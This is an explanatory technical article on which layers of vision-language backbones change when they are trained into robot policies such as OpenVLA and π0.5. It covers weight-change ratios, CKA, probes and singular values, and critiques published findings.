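# Which layers of a vision-language backbone change most when it learns robot actions

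## How a vision-language model becomes a robot policy, and how a layer's change is measured

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs commands for a robot. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes models that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. Instead of training a VLA from scratch, developers usually start with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, and train it further on recorded demonstrations of robots doing tasks. Google DeepMind's RT-2 made this the standard design, and OpenVLA followed it with public weights. Developers use this design mainly because robot demonstrations are scarce and expensive to collect, while a VLM has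 already learned from web data to recognize objects such as mugs and tell them apart by color.

The further training changes the network's weights, and therefore what its layers compute. When both versions are public, anyone can compare the VLM with the resulting VLA layer by layer. This can help people who build robots decide which layers to freeze or delete, and find where a policy loses the VLM's language ability. But "change" can mean several things, and the results of a comparison depend on the network's architecture and how it was trained.

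### From camera image to action

A VLA's backbone is the part that comes from the VLM. It consists of a vision encoder, a language decoder, and a small network between them called the projector.

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a robot policy, OpenVLA, whose backbone is the VLM Prismatic-7B. A camera image of 224 by 224 pixels goes through two vision encoders in parallel, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which together have about 600 million parameters. Each encoder divides the image into 256 patches and outputs one vector per patch. The model then concatenates the two vectors for each patch, so the sequence stays 256 entries long and each entry combines DINOv2's spatial detail with SigLIP's more semantic features.

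The projector maps each joined vector to the width that the decoder expects. *OpenVLA* describes it as having two layers, while *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which introduced the faster variant OpenVLA-OFT, describes three. Three is the right count for comparing weights, since Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter Redundancy in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured the change in three projector layers, named fc1, fc2 and fc3.

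The decoder is the language model Llama 2. *ROCKET* (2026), a later paper that modifies OpenVLA, reports that the decoder has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 32 attention heads per layer. It receives a single sequence made up of the image vectors followed by the vectors for the words of the prompt. The decoder handles image patches and words in the same way, as tokens that each have a vector.

Each decoder layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP (also known as the feed-forward block, or FFN) works on each token separately. Neither block replaces a token's vector. Each one adds its output to that vector, and the running sum is the residual stream. With the normalisation steps left out, layer $l$ computes

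$$h'_l = h_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(h_{l-1}), \qquad h_l = h'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(h'_l).$$

After twenty layers, a token's vector is therefore the original input plus forty additions, each of which depends on the ones before it. This makes it hard to attribute a change to a particular layer, because the activations after layer 20 can differ greatly between the VLM and the VLA even if layer 20's weights are identical in both.

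π0.5, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is a smaller model with a different lineage. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi_{0.5}$*, started from the VLM PaliGemma, which uses SigLIP alone as its vision encoder. Its decoder, a Gemma language model, has 18 layers and a width of 2,048. Layer numbers consequently do not carry over between the two models: layer 16 is the halfway point in OpenVLA and close to the top in π0.5. Late layers, meaning roughly the last quarter of the decoder, are layers 24 to 31 in OpenVLA (counting from 0) and the last four or five in π0.5.

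### Where image and text mix

Some early VLMs had dedicated cross-modal layers, in which language features attended to vision features. Open models have since converged on what *OpenVLA* describes as a "patch-as-token" design, and neither OpenVLA nor π0.5 has such layers. Image and text instead mix through ordinary attention in the decoder, which has 32 layers in OpenVLA and 18 in π0.5. Any of these layers can mix them, so we have to measure which ones do it most.

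OpenVLA's decoder is causal, so each token can draw only on tokens earlier in the sequence, and the image patches come before the instruction. Instruction tokens can therefore use information from the image, but the vectors at image positions contain nothing about the instruction at any layer. In π0.5, attention runs both ways across images, prompt and robot state, so the vector for a patch showing a mug may encode that this is the mug the instruction mentions.

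*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenVLA and π0.5 partly because of this contrast. Researchers often average the vectors over all image tokens and report how far the "visual representation" moved. In OpenVLA that average is purely visual at every layer. In π0.5 it may also include non-visual information, possibly more of it in deeper layers, so the term can refer to different quantities in the two models.

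### Training routes

The oldest route leaves the architecture alone and turns actions into words. OpenVLA's action is a set of seven numbers that describe a small movement of the gripper and whether it opens or closes. For each number, the developers cut the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of the training data into 256 bins. They then overwrote the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary with tokens for those bins. Training is ordinary next-token prediction, except that only the action tokens count towards the loss:

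$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = -\sum_{j \in \text{action}} \log p_\theta\left(y_j \mid y_{<j}, \text{image}, \text{instruction}\right).$$

This loss does not reward the model for still being able to answer questions about a picture. OpenVLA's final training run made 27 passes through a mixture of 970,000 demonstrations, whereas VLM training typically makes one or two passes through its data. The run could update every part of the backbone, including the vision encoder.

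Representing actions as tokens slows the policy down. A plan of 50 steps with seven numbers per step needs 350 tokens under simple binning. The FAST tokeniser reduces the number of tokens by applying a discrete cosine transform to each action dimension, rounding the result and compressing it with byte-pair encoding. Even so, *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FAST version of π0 needs about 750 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card to predict one second of motion.

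So another family of models adds new layers that output real numbers directly. OpenVLA-OFT swaps the decoder's output layer for a four-layer MLP, an action head. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, adds an action expert, which is a second and smaller transformer running alongside the backbone. *$\pi_0$* (2024) gives the sizes: 300 million new parameters, starting from random values, next to PaliGemma's three billion. The expert learns by flow matching. Training mixes a true sequence of actions $a$ with random noise $\omega$ in proportion $\tau$,

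$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega,$$

and penalises the squared error of the expert's prediction of $\omega - a$, the direction from the actions to the noise. At run time π0.5 starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps.

Where the training signal enters the backbone may matter as much to a layer-by-layer comparison as the loss. With action tokens, the signal enters at the top of the decoder and propagates down. In the π models, layer $l$ of the expert attends to the keys and values of layer $l$ of the backbone (the vectors attention uses to select and copy information), so the flow-matching signal can enter all 18 layers directly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes a third arrangement in NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, in which the backbone first encodes the observation and the action module then cross-attends to the result.

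When flow matching is the only loss, as in π0, the MLP in the backbone's last layer gets no gradient, because no part of the action expert uses its output. Finding that MLP nearly unchanged after training is therefore not evidence that late layers were already well suited to control.

Developers also choose how many weights to free. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains a thin correction:

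$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 64$, the correction has about 3% as many parameters as the matrix. The saving in memory is large. Physical Intelligence's *openpi*, the company's public code, asks for more than 70 GB of graphics memory for full fine-tuning and more than 22.5 GB with LoRA. *Beyond Success* (2025) fine-tuned π0.5 this way on a single card, training only the adapters and the action expert. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, put rank-64 adapters on every layer of a much smaller backbone and trained them with an action head that regresses continuous values.

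Low rank limits the number of independent directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not the size of the change. A large change along a few directions can shift activations more than a diffuse change across the whole matrix. Any weight comparison also has to add $BA$ back into $W$ first, or it will show no change.

The other training data matters too. RT-2 was trained on web images and text together with robot data, so the loss kept rewarding language ability. The first stage of π0.5's training ran for 280,000 steps on several kinds of robot data, image captions, question answering and object localisation, and 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks. A second stage of 80,000 steps added the action expert and kept some of the web data. OpenVLA was trained only on robot demonstrations. OpenVLA and π0.5 therefore differ in decoder, attention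 pattern, action format and data, and any of these could explain a difference in which layers changed.

### Knowledge insulation

A new action expert starts with random weights. Driess and colleagues argue that the gradients it sends back early in training disturb a backbone that was working well, and they block those gradients. The tool is the stop-gradient operator, $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$, which passes a value forward unchanged but has a derivative of zero. Write $b$ for backbone and $a$ for action expert, with $Q$, $K$ and $V$ the queries, keys and values of attention. For the expert's tokens, the attention weights and the output become

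$$(P_{ab},\ P_{aa}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^{\top},\ Q_a K_a^{\top}\right), \qquad E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa} V_a.$$

Backbone tokens never attend to the expert's tokens, so gradients from the flow-matching loss can reach the backbone's weights only through $K_b$ and $V_b$. The operator blocks those gradients at every layer, but the expert can still attend to all of the backbone's keys and values. *FineART* (2026), which trains a policy for a two-armed robot, gives the resulting gradient as $\nabla_{\theta_{\text{VLM}}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = 0$.

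On its own this would be a bad idea, because the backbone would learn nothing from the robot data. Driess and colleagues tried freezing the backbone and report a success rate of 0%. A VLM that has never trained on robot data does not represent what an action expert needs. Their recipe therefore trains the backbone at the same time to predict FAST action tokens, with web data mixed in, and discards those tokens at run time. An insulated backbone therefore still adapts to robot control, through the token loss.

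On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. On a drawer task in an unfamiliar room, the insulated model followed instructions better than the versions that let the gradients through. Its advantage is less clear in other results. On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks with a real arm, it scored 0.55 against π0's 0.49, a gap smaller than the 0.09 margin of error on each score. On the long tasks of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, it reached 85.8%, while OpenVLA-OFT reached 94.5%. A model trained jointly without the gradient block also followed instructions well when web data was included, so some of the benefit attributed to insulation may come from the data.

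Dalal and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion after rebuilding the recipe on a small model, VLA-Adapter, and testing it on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the benchmark's scenes and instructions. The rebuilt version averaged 48.5%, against 61.0% for plain VLA-Adapter, and scored zero when objects swapped positions. Their test used a backbone of half a billion parameters and far less data than Physical Intelligence has, so it is weak evidence about the original at full scale, but it does show that the recipe does not always help. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, nonetheless treats the recipe as a refinement that applies across the families of action output.

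The evidence for damage to the backbone is mostly behavioural. For example, a robot that should pick up a spoon grasps a piece of trash, and Driess and colleagues infer that gradients from the expert interfered with the VLM's existing knowledge. Physical Intelligence's plain-language account, *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025), offers this as one hypothesis. Comparing layers before and after training is a more direct way to look for damage.

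Two checkpoints with "π0.5" in their names can have very different training histories, so it is worth checking which ones a study compared. The original paper added the expert in a second stage and trained it jointly with the backbone. The weights that most outsiders download come from *openpi*, whose documentation describes them as trained with knowledge insulation. That code currently supports only the flow-matching output for π0.5, so if someone uses it to fine-tune the full model on LIBERO, every update to the backbone comes from the gradient that insulation blocks.

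### Relative weight change

The most direct comparison needs no images and no robot. Take the same matrix from both checkpoints, subtract, and divide the size of the difference by the size of the original. Zhang and colleagues write it as

$$\Delta W_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\lVert W^{\text{VLA}} - W^{\text{VLM}} \rVert_2}{\lVert W^{\text{VLM}} \rVert_2}.$$

A value of 0.05 means the weights moved by a twentieth of their original length. Matrices differ in scale, so without dividing by the original length, the largest ones would dominate the comparison.

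The denominator should use the base checkpoint, the exact one from which training began. For OpenVLA that is Prismatic-7B. Using plain Llama 2 would also count the changes from when Prismatic's developers trained the language model to handle images. The action expert's weights started out random, so it has no base checkpoint and the measure does not apply to it. OpenVLA's 256 action tokens are a borderline case because they reuse old vocabulary slots for new meanings, and a large change there mostly reflects that reassignment.

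A single number per matrix is coarse, so Zhang and colleagues measure change in smaller units. They compute the ratio along individual rows or columns, then average it over the rows that belong to one attention head. For an MLP, they accumulate it over the three matrices that share a hidden channel. If "accumulate" means a plain sum, a channel's score is the sum of three ratios while a head's score is an average, so comparing the raw scores would make MLPs appear to change more than attention.

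The measure does not show how a change affects the model's behavior. A shift along a direction that the activations never use counts the same as an equal shift along one that steers the arm. Even a large change can have no effect. In the MLPs of Llama and Gemma, doubling one of the input matrices (the "up" projection) and halving the output matrix leaves the block's function unchanged, yet the relative changes are 1.0 and 0.5. Training is unlikely to do that by accident, but smaller offsetting changes are possible. Zhang and colleagues warn that greater divergence does not necessarily mean greater importance, so they also deleted parameters and observed the effect on the robot.

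### CKA and cosine similarity

Feeding the same inputs to both checkpoints and comparing their activations gets closer to function. The difference at a given layer is representation drift. For a single input with activation $h$ before training and $\tilde{h}$ after, the simplest version is the relative distance $\lVert \tilde{h} - h \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$. Another is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(h, \tilde{h}) = \frac{h \cdot \tilde{h}}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert \tilde{h} \rVert},$$

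which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 0 when they are at right angles.

Both compare feature by feature. Feature 7 before training has to correspond to feature 7 afterwards, or the score drops. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) drops this requirement by comparing relations between inputs: whether two scenes that were close together in the old activations are still close together in the new ones. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks. Put the activations for $n$ inputs into a matrix $X$ with one row per input, do the same for the other checkpoint to get $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA is then

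$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

For example, take three inputs and one feature whose centred values are $(-1, 0, 1)$ before training and $(-1, 1, 0)$ after. The products of matching entries are 1, 0 and 0, so $X^{\top}Y = 1$, and its square is 1. $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ are both 2. The result is $1/(2 \times 2) = 0.25$.

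The same number comes out of the relations between inputs. Multiply every pair of values to get a three-by-three table for each checkpoint:

$$XX^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad YY^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Inputs 1 and 3 were opposites before training, and inputs 1 and 2 are opposites after it. The tables agree only in the top left corner, so their overlap is 1. Each table has length 2, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) also explains CKA as the cosine between two centred tables of pairwise similarities.

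Centring can change the result substantially. If we add 10 to every value, giving $(9, 10, 11)$ and $(9, 11, 10)$, and skip the subtraction, the formula returns $301^2/302^2$, or about 0.99, because the large shared offset outweighs the effect of the rearrangement. Ordinary cosine similarity does not include this subtraction.

Some similarity measures count two representations as equal whenever an invertible linear map turns one into the other. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any such measure gives the same score to any two full-rank representations when there are at least as many features as inputs. OpenVLA's decoder has 4,096 features, so with 1,000 images such a measure could not tell one full-rank representation from another. CKA avoids this problem because it ignores only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling.

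Because CKA ignores these transformations, it can miss changes that matter to the next layer. If every activation is rotated by 90 degrees in a plane, CKA stays at 1, while the cosine similarity between a vector in that plane and its rotated version falls to 0. The rotation could severely disrupt the next layer, whose weights depend on information arriving along particular directions. A CKA of 1 means that the geometry survived, but not necessarily that the rest of the network can still use it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also lists statistical weaknesses of CKA, such as sensitivity to duplicated or unequally scaled features.

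Studies also differ in what they feed into the formula. Shi and colleagues average the activations over image tokens, over text tokens, or over both, and compare three stages: the VLM, the VLA after general robot training, and the VLA after further training on one benchmark. Their drift score then averages CKA over all layers,

$$\mathrm{DriftCKA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \mathrm{CKA}\left(H_l^{\text{old}}, H_l^{\text{new}}\right),$$

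so a high value means little drift, despite the name. The average is good for asking whether text representations moved more than visual ones. It cannot locate the movement at a depth, because one badly disrupted layer and a mild change everywhere can give the same mean.

### Probes

A probe asks a narrower question: can the position of the gripper, say, still be read from layer 12? Researchers freeze the network, collect activations $h_l$ for many inputs, and fit a small model to predict the quantity. The usual choice is linear, $\hat{y} = w \cdot h_l + c$. How well it does on inputs it has not seen is the quantity's decodability at that layer. For a continuous quantity the usual score is

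$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

with $\bar{y}$ the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Fitting one probe per layer on each checkpoint gives two curves over depth, and the gap between them shows where training made the quantity easier or harder to read.

A probe can miss a large change. If training rotates the activations, a new probe trained on them learns rotated weights and scores the same as before. Applying the old probe to the new activations would detect the rotation, since it tests whether the information is still stored in the same directions.

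Shi and colleagues raise a more serious limit of representation studies in general, which is that they show what a layer encodes but not whether the policy uses it. Gripper position may be easy to decode from layer 12 even though the policy does not use that encoding to choose its action. A failed linear probe is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form that a linear model cannot extract.

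### Neurons

Inside each MLP the unit of analysis is the hidden channel, or neuron. In Llama and Gemma each neuron $j$ has two input vectors, $g_j$ (gate) and $u_j$ (up), and one output vector $v_j$ (down). For an input $x$ the block computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\,v_j, \qquad a_j(x) = \sigma(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The number $a_j(x)$ is how strongly the neuron fires, and $v_j$ is what it adds to the residual stream when it does. Each of π0.5's backbone layers has 16,384 neurons.

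That offers several ways to compare checkpoints. One can measure how far a neuron's three vectors moved, or record which inputs make it fire before and after training. A third way is to multiply $v_j$ by the decoder's output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$s_j = W_{\text{out}}\,v_j.$$

The neuron pushes the model towards the tokens with the highest scores. In OpenVLA, 256 tokens in the vocabulary represent robot actions, so the scores can identify neurons that came to promote actions during training.

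The score $s_j$ measures only a neuron's direct contribution to the output. A neuron in layer 5 also feeds the attention and MLP blocks of the 26 layers above it, and $s_j$ omits those indirect effects, so the scores are more informative near the top of the decoder than near the bottom. In models such as π0, where a continuous expert produces the movement, the vocabulary is not on the path to the action. A change spread over thousands of neurons may also not stand out in any single one.

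### How drift accumulates with depth

Suppose now that training changes every layer by the same amount. Will the activations show the same drift everywhere?

Take a residual network in which each activation is a single number and layer $l$ computes $h_l = h_{l-1} + w\,h_{l-1}$. Before training $w = 0.20$, so every layer multiplies its input by 1.20. After training $w = 0.22$ and the factor is 1.22. The relative weight change is 10% in every layer. After $n$ layers, the ratio of new to old activation is $(1.22/1.20)^n$. With an input of 1:

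| Layers passed | Activation before training | Activation after training | Difference | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.7% | 1 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 7.30 | 18% | 1 |
| 18 | 26.6 | 35.8 | 35% | 1 |
| 32 | 342 | 580 | 70% | 1 |

Each layer passes on the discrepancy it receives and adds the same small amount of its own, so the difference is 35% at the depth of π0.5's decoder and 70% at the depth of OpenVLA's. A plot of activation drift would rise steadily with depth and could wrongly suggest that training mainly changed the late layers.

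The last column needs several inputs because CKA compares the relations between them. For inputs of $-1$, 0 and 1, the old network gives $-342$, 0 and 342 after 32 layers, and the new one gives $-580$, 0 and 580. These outputs differ only in scale, and CKA does not depend on scale, so it is exactly 1. Cosine similarity is also 1 for the inputs $-1$ and 1, and is undefined for 0. The same change is therefore 10% in every layer by weights, up to 70% by activation distance, and zero by CKA, and all three measurements are correct.

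Squared distance differs even more between layers. For an input of 1, it is 0.0004 after the first layer and about 57,000 after the last. Dalal and colleagues penalise the mean squared difference between a VLA's hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the VLM, averaged over all decoder layers. In this toy network, nearly all of that average would come from the top few layers.

Drift builds up less in real decoders than in this toy network. Llama and Gemma normalise the input to each block, which keeps a difference in scale alone from compounding, and the changes that training makes in different layers can partly cancel. Those changes can also alter the direction of activations, which normalisation does not undo. The percentages in the table therefore don't predict the drift in OpenVLA, but drift measured at a late layer of a real decoder still includes drift from earlier layers. One way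 to isolate a layer's own change is to give its old and new versions the same input and compare the outputs. In the toy network, that test gives 1.7% at every depth.

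## Weight changes in OpenVLA and π0.5

Comparing weights avoids the build-up of drift from layer to layer. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared the weights of Prismatic with those of OpenVLA, and the weights of PaliGemma with those of π0.5. To find parameters that a robot policy can do without, they scored attention heads and MLP channels, which are small enough to delete one by one. OpenVLA's decoder has 1,024 heads and about 352,000 channels, while π0.5's has 144 heads and about 295,000 channels.

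### From matrices to heads and channels

The algorithm computes the relative change along rows or columns, depending on where a unit keeps its weights. An MLP channel's gate and up vectors are rows of their matrices, and its down vector is a column. If the algorithm simply adds up the three ratios, channel $j$ scores

$$c_j = \frac{\lVert \Delta g_j \rVert}{\lVert g_j \rVert} + \frac{\lVert \Delta u_j \rVert}{\lVert u_j \rVert} + \frac{\lVert \Delta v_j \rVert}{\lVert v_j \rVert}.$$

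A head's score is an average over its rows, and each head in Llama 2 has 128 rows in the query matrix alone. If every vector in the decoder changed by 4%, each head would score 0.04 and each channel would score 0.12.

Each layer of Gemma has eight query heads that share one set of keys and values. A change in the shared matrices therefore cannot be attributed to any one head, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how it affects a head's score. π0.5's action expert reads the backbone through those keys and values. If the scores cover only the query side, training could have changed the keys and values, the expert's main source of information, a great deal without the map showing it.

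The paper also describes the ranking inconsistently. Its formulas for the deletion tests rank parameters by $|\Delta W|$, the absolute size of the change, while its algorithm ranks them by the ratio. The map captions refer to relative change, which matches the algorithm.

### The two decoders

Zhang and colleagues present the results as heat maps, which run from bright yellow for little change to dark blue for a lot. They give no layer averages, so the maps show where the change is larger but not by how much.

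| Component | Layers | Heads per layer | MLP channels per layer | Where relative change is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA: Llama 2 decoder | 32 | 32 | 11,008 | Layer 0 and layers 24–31 |
| OpenVLA: DINOv2 | 24 | 16 | 4,096 | Early layers |
| OpenVLA: SigLIP | 27 | 16 | 4,304 | Later layers |
| π0.5: Gemma decoder | 18 | 8 | 16,384 | Layers 1–9 |
| π0.5: SigLIP | 27 | 16 | 4,304 | MLPs in layers 3–15 and 25–26 |

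In OpenVLA's decoder, the change in layer 0 is dense. Layers 1 to 23 stay relatively stable, and the change increases again in layers 24 to 31, the last quarter of the decoder. π0.5 shows nearly the reverse pattern, with layer 0 changing least, layers 1 to 9 changing most, and layers 10 to 17 changing slightly less than layers 1 to 9. OpenVLA therefore partly supports the idea that robot training mainly changes the late layers, but π0.5 does not support it.

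Zhang and colleagues attribute the change in OpenVLA's layer 0 to the fusion of image and text, and the change in its last layers to the mapping onto actions. They suggest that in π0.5, layer 0 keeps a general ability to parse text while layers 1 to 9 redirect attention to the robot's task. These are interpretations of color patterns, and no experiment in the paper tests them.

Image tokens seem unlikely to explain the change in OpenVLA's layer 0, because Prismatic, the model OpenVLA started from, already passed image tokens through that layer. Action tokens are a more likely cause. OpenVLA feeds each action token it predicts back in as input, and these tokens reuse vocabulary entries that previously had other meanings. But π0.5 also trained on action tokens in its first stage, mixed with much more text and other data, and its layer 0 hardly changed.

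Zhang and colleagues also do not specify whether the maps describe the general OpenVLA checkpoint or the one they used for their deletion tests. The latter must have been fine-tuned on LIBERO, because it succeeds on 84.7% of LIBERO-Spatial tasks. If the maps describe the fine-tuned checkpoint, they show the combined weight changes from two rounds of robot training.

In OpenVLA's MLPs, the weight changes form strips because some channels change much more than their neighbors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowledge about acting in the world is stored in specific channels. Alternatively, those channels may have had small weights to begin with.

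### Vision encoders and projector

OpenVLA's DINOv2 vision encoder changed mostly in its early layers, in both attention and MLPs. Zhang and colleagues connect this with low-level visual cues for grasping and avoiding obstacles. OpenVLA's other vision encoder, SigLIP, changed more in its deeper layers, and its MLP channels generally changed more than DINOv2's.

π0.5 has only SigLIP, with the same dimensions as OpenVLA's copy, but the pattern is different. Its attention heads changed mildly. Its MLPs changed strongly across a wide middle band, layers 3 to 15, and again in the last two layers. One possible reason is that SigLIP has to supply all the visual information in π0.5, including the spatial detail that DINOv2 provides in OpenVLA. The two models also differ in training data and in the VLM they started from, so this is only a guess.

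In OpenVLA's projector, the weights changed more towards the decoder. The first layer, fc1, which takes in the joined 2,176-number vectors from the two encoders, changed least, while fc2 and fc3 changed far more. π0.5's projector is a single linear map from 1,152 to 2,048 numbers, so it has no separate layers to compare.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two encoders' MLPs but do not otherwise rank components against each other. Their maps show which part of the vision encoder and which part of the decoder changed most, but not which of those two parts changed more.

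### The denominator problem

A relative change can be large because the weights moved a lot or because they were small before training. The second cause may be common with Adam and its variants, the optimizers developers normally use for transformers. They divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so every weight moves by a roughly similar amount at each step, regardless of the size of its gradients or of the weight itself.

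Suppose that each of the $n$ weights in a row moves by $\delta$, and that their typical (root-mean-square) size was $s$. The relative change is

$$\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{s\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\delta}{s}.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.001, a row with typical weights of 0.02 changes by 5%, and a row with typical weights of 0.005 changes by 20%. Training moves both rows by the same amount, but the second would appear to have changed four times as much on a heat map.

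Averaging over rows can exaggerate this. If a head has two rows, of lengths 1 and 0.1, and each moves by 0.01, the rows change by 1% and 10%, so the head scores 5.5%. Treating the two rows as a single matrix gives about 1.4%. The short row contributes most of the 5.5% even though it holds only 1% of the head's squared weight.

The dark band at OpenVLA's layer 0 could therefore mean that robot training changed the weights most there, or that Llama 2's weights were small there. The contrast with π0.5 may also partly reflect a difference between Llama and Gemma that predates robot training. This is an inference from how the score is calculated, and nobody has shown that it explains the maps. Zhang and colleagues show neither the absolute changes nor the original weight sizes, and they do not control for weight size in any other way. However, they found that in both decoders, deleting the highest-scoring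 MLP channels does much less harm than deleting the lowest-scoring ones, as one would expect if many of the high-scoring channels had small weights.

The assumption of equal movement is only approximate. After 10,000 steps, a weight ends up about 10,000 step lengths from where it started if its gradient keeps the same sign, but only about 100 if the sign is random, because the steps mostly cancel. Layers whose weights the robot data consistently pushes in the same direction should therefore move further in absolute terms, which would also affect the ratio.

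There is also some direct evidence that the ratio reflects more than the starting weights. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) adapted five existing VLAs to new conditions, training one component at a time while freezing the rest, and measured the same kind of ratio for each. The ratio was highest for the vision encoders when the look of the scene changed, and for the language backbone when the wording of the instructions changed. Each model started from the same weights in both cases, so the denominators were identical and cannot explain the difference.

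However, Syed and colleagues did not measure the ratio for single layers. The only decoder they divided was OpenVLA-OFT's, which they split into an early and a late part. They also caution that how far a component moves depends on the optimization protocol as well as on how much it needed to change. Plotting the absolute change next to the relative change for OpenVLA and π0.5 would show how much of the layer pattern comes from the denominators.

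Even without this problem, a map of weight changes would be a poor guide to behavior. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) blended the weights of PaliGemma with those of π0-FAST, the version of π0 that predicts action tokens. One blend was 90% π0-FAST and 10% PaliGemma. Each of its weight changes is nine tenths as large as in π0-FAST, so its heat map would show the same pattern, only slightly paler. But its average success rate on three LIBERO suites was about 12%, compared with 80% for π0-FAST.

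### Token embeddings

Before layer 0, the decoder looks up a vector for each text token in an embedding table. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) compared PaliGemma's table with those of π0 and π0.5. They wanted to teach the VLM a new token for a particular object, such as the user's own cup, and then copy the token's vector into the policy, which can work only if the two models' tables are still aligned. Each table has 257,152 rows, and the models share a vocabulary, so a given row represents the same token in every table.

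For π0.5, the mean cosine similarity between a token's old and new vectors is 0.946, with a standard deviation of 0.066. CKA, computed over tokens instead of images, is 0.986. For about 99% of tokens, the vector in the new table nearest to the old one belongs to the same token. π0's table is nearly identical to PaliGemma's, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.999999.

The individual embedding vectors in π0.5 did move, so Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the embedding space stays largely unchanged is true only of its geometry. A cosine of 0.946 corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 33% of their length, which is a large change in the units of the heat maps. The tokens remain easy to match because unrelated vectors in 2,048 dimensions tend to be much more than 19 degrees apart.

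The embeddings seem to have moved during π0.5's original training. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of π0.5 for 60,000 steps each, one on data from a simulator and one on data from a real arm. The mean cosine and CKA are the same for both versions to six decimal places. If fine-tuning had moved the embeddings noticeably, two such different datasets would be very unlikely to produce identical numbers.

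The difference in average embedding change between π0 and π0.5 probably comes from their losses. π0 was trained with flow matching alone, which sends a gradient only to the embeddings of tokens that appear in the prompt. Robot instructions use a tiny part of the vocabulary, so π0's average mostly covers embeddings that training never updated. π0.5 was also trained to predict tokens. Gemma uses the same embedding table for input tokens and for scoring possible outputs, so each prediction can change every token's embedding. An average over only the words in robot instructions would be more informative for both models.

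Lee and colleagues link their result to earlier studies of language models, in which fine-tuning changed the embeddings and lower layers less than the upper layers. Layer 0 of π0.5 fits that pattern, but π0.5's layers 1 to 9 and OpenVLA's layer 0 do not.

### Singular values

Another weight-level comparison looks at the shape of whole matrices. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces,

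$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top},$$

where each piece responds to one input direction $v_k$ and writes to one output direction $u_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of that piece. If the values, sorted from largest to smallest, fall steeply, a few directions do most of the work. A flatter curve means that the matrix spreads its effect over many directions.

Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) plotted these curves for OpenVLA in *Don't Run with Scissors* and found them flatter than those of Llama 2. They summarized each curve by dividing the area under it by the number of singular values. This score rises from 1.32 to 1.55 for the language weights and from 0.84 to 0.92 for the vision encoders.

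The score mixes flatness with size. On a linear axis, it is roughly the average singular value. Singular values of 5 and 0 average 2.5, while 4 and 3 average 3.5. Both matrices have the same overall size, since $5^2 = 4^2 + 3^2$, so the higher score here comes from a flatter spectrum. But a matrix with values 7 and 0 also scores 3.5, even though its spectrum is fully concentrated. Making all of Llama 2's weights 17% larger would raise the score from 1.32 to 1.55 without flattening anything. The evidence for flattening is therefore mainly in the plotted curves. Flattening would fit with the finding by Aissi and colleagues that π0.5's weight changes spread over many singular directions, since a diffuse change tends to raise the small singular values.

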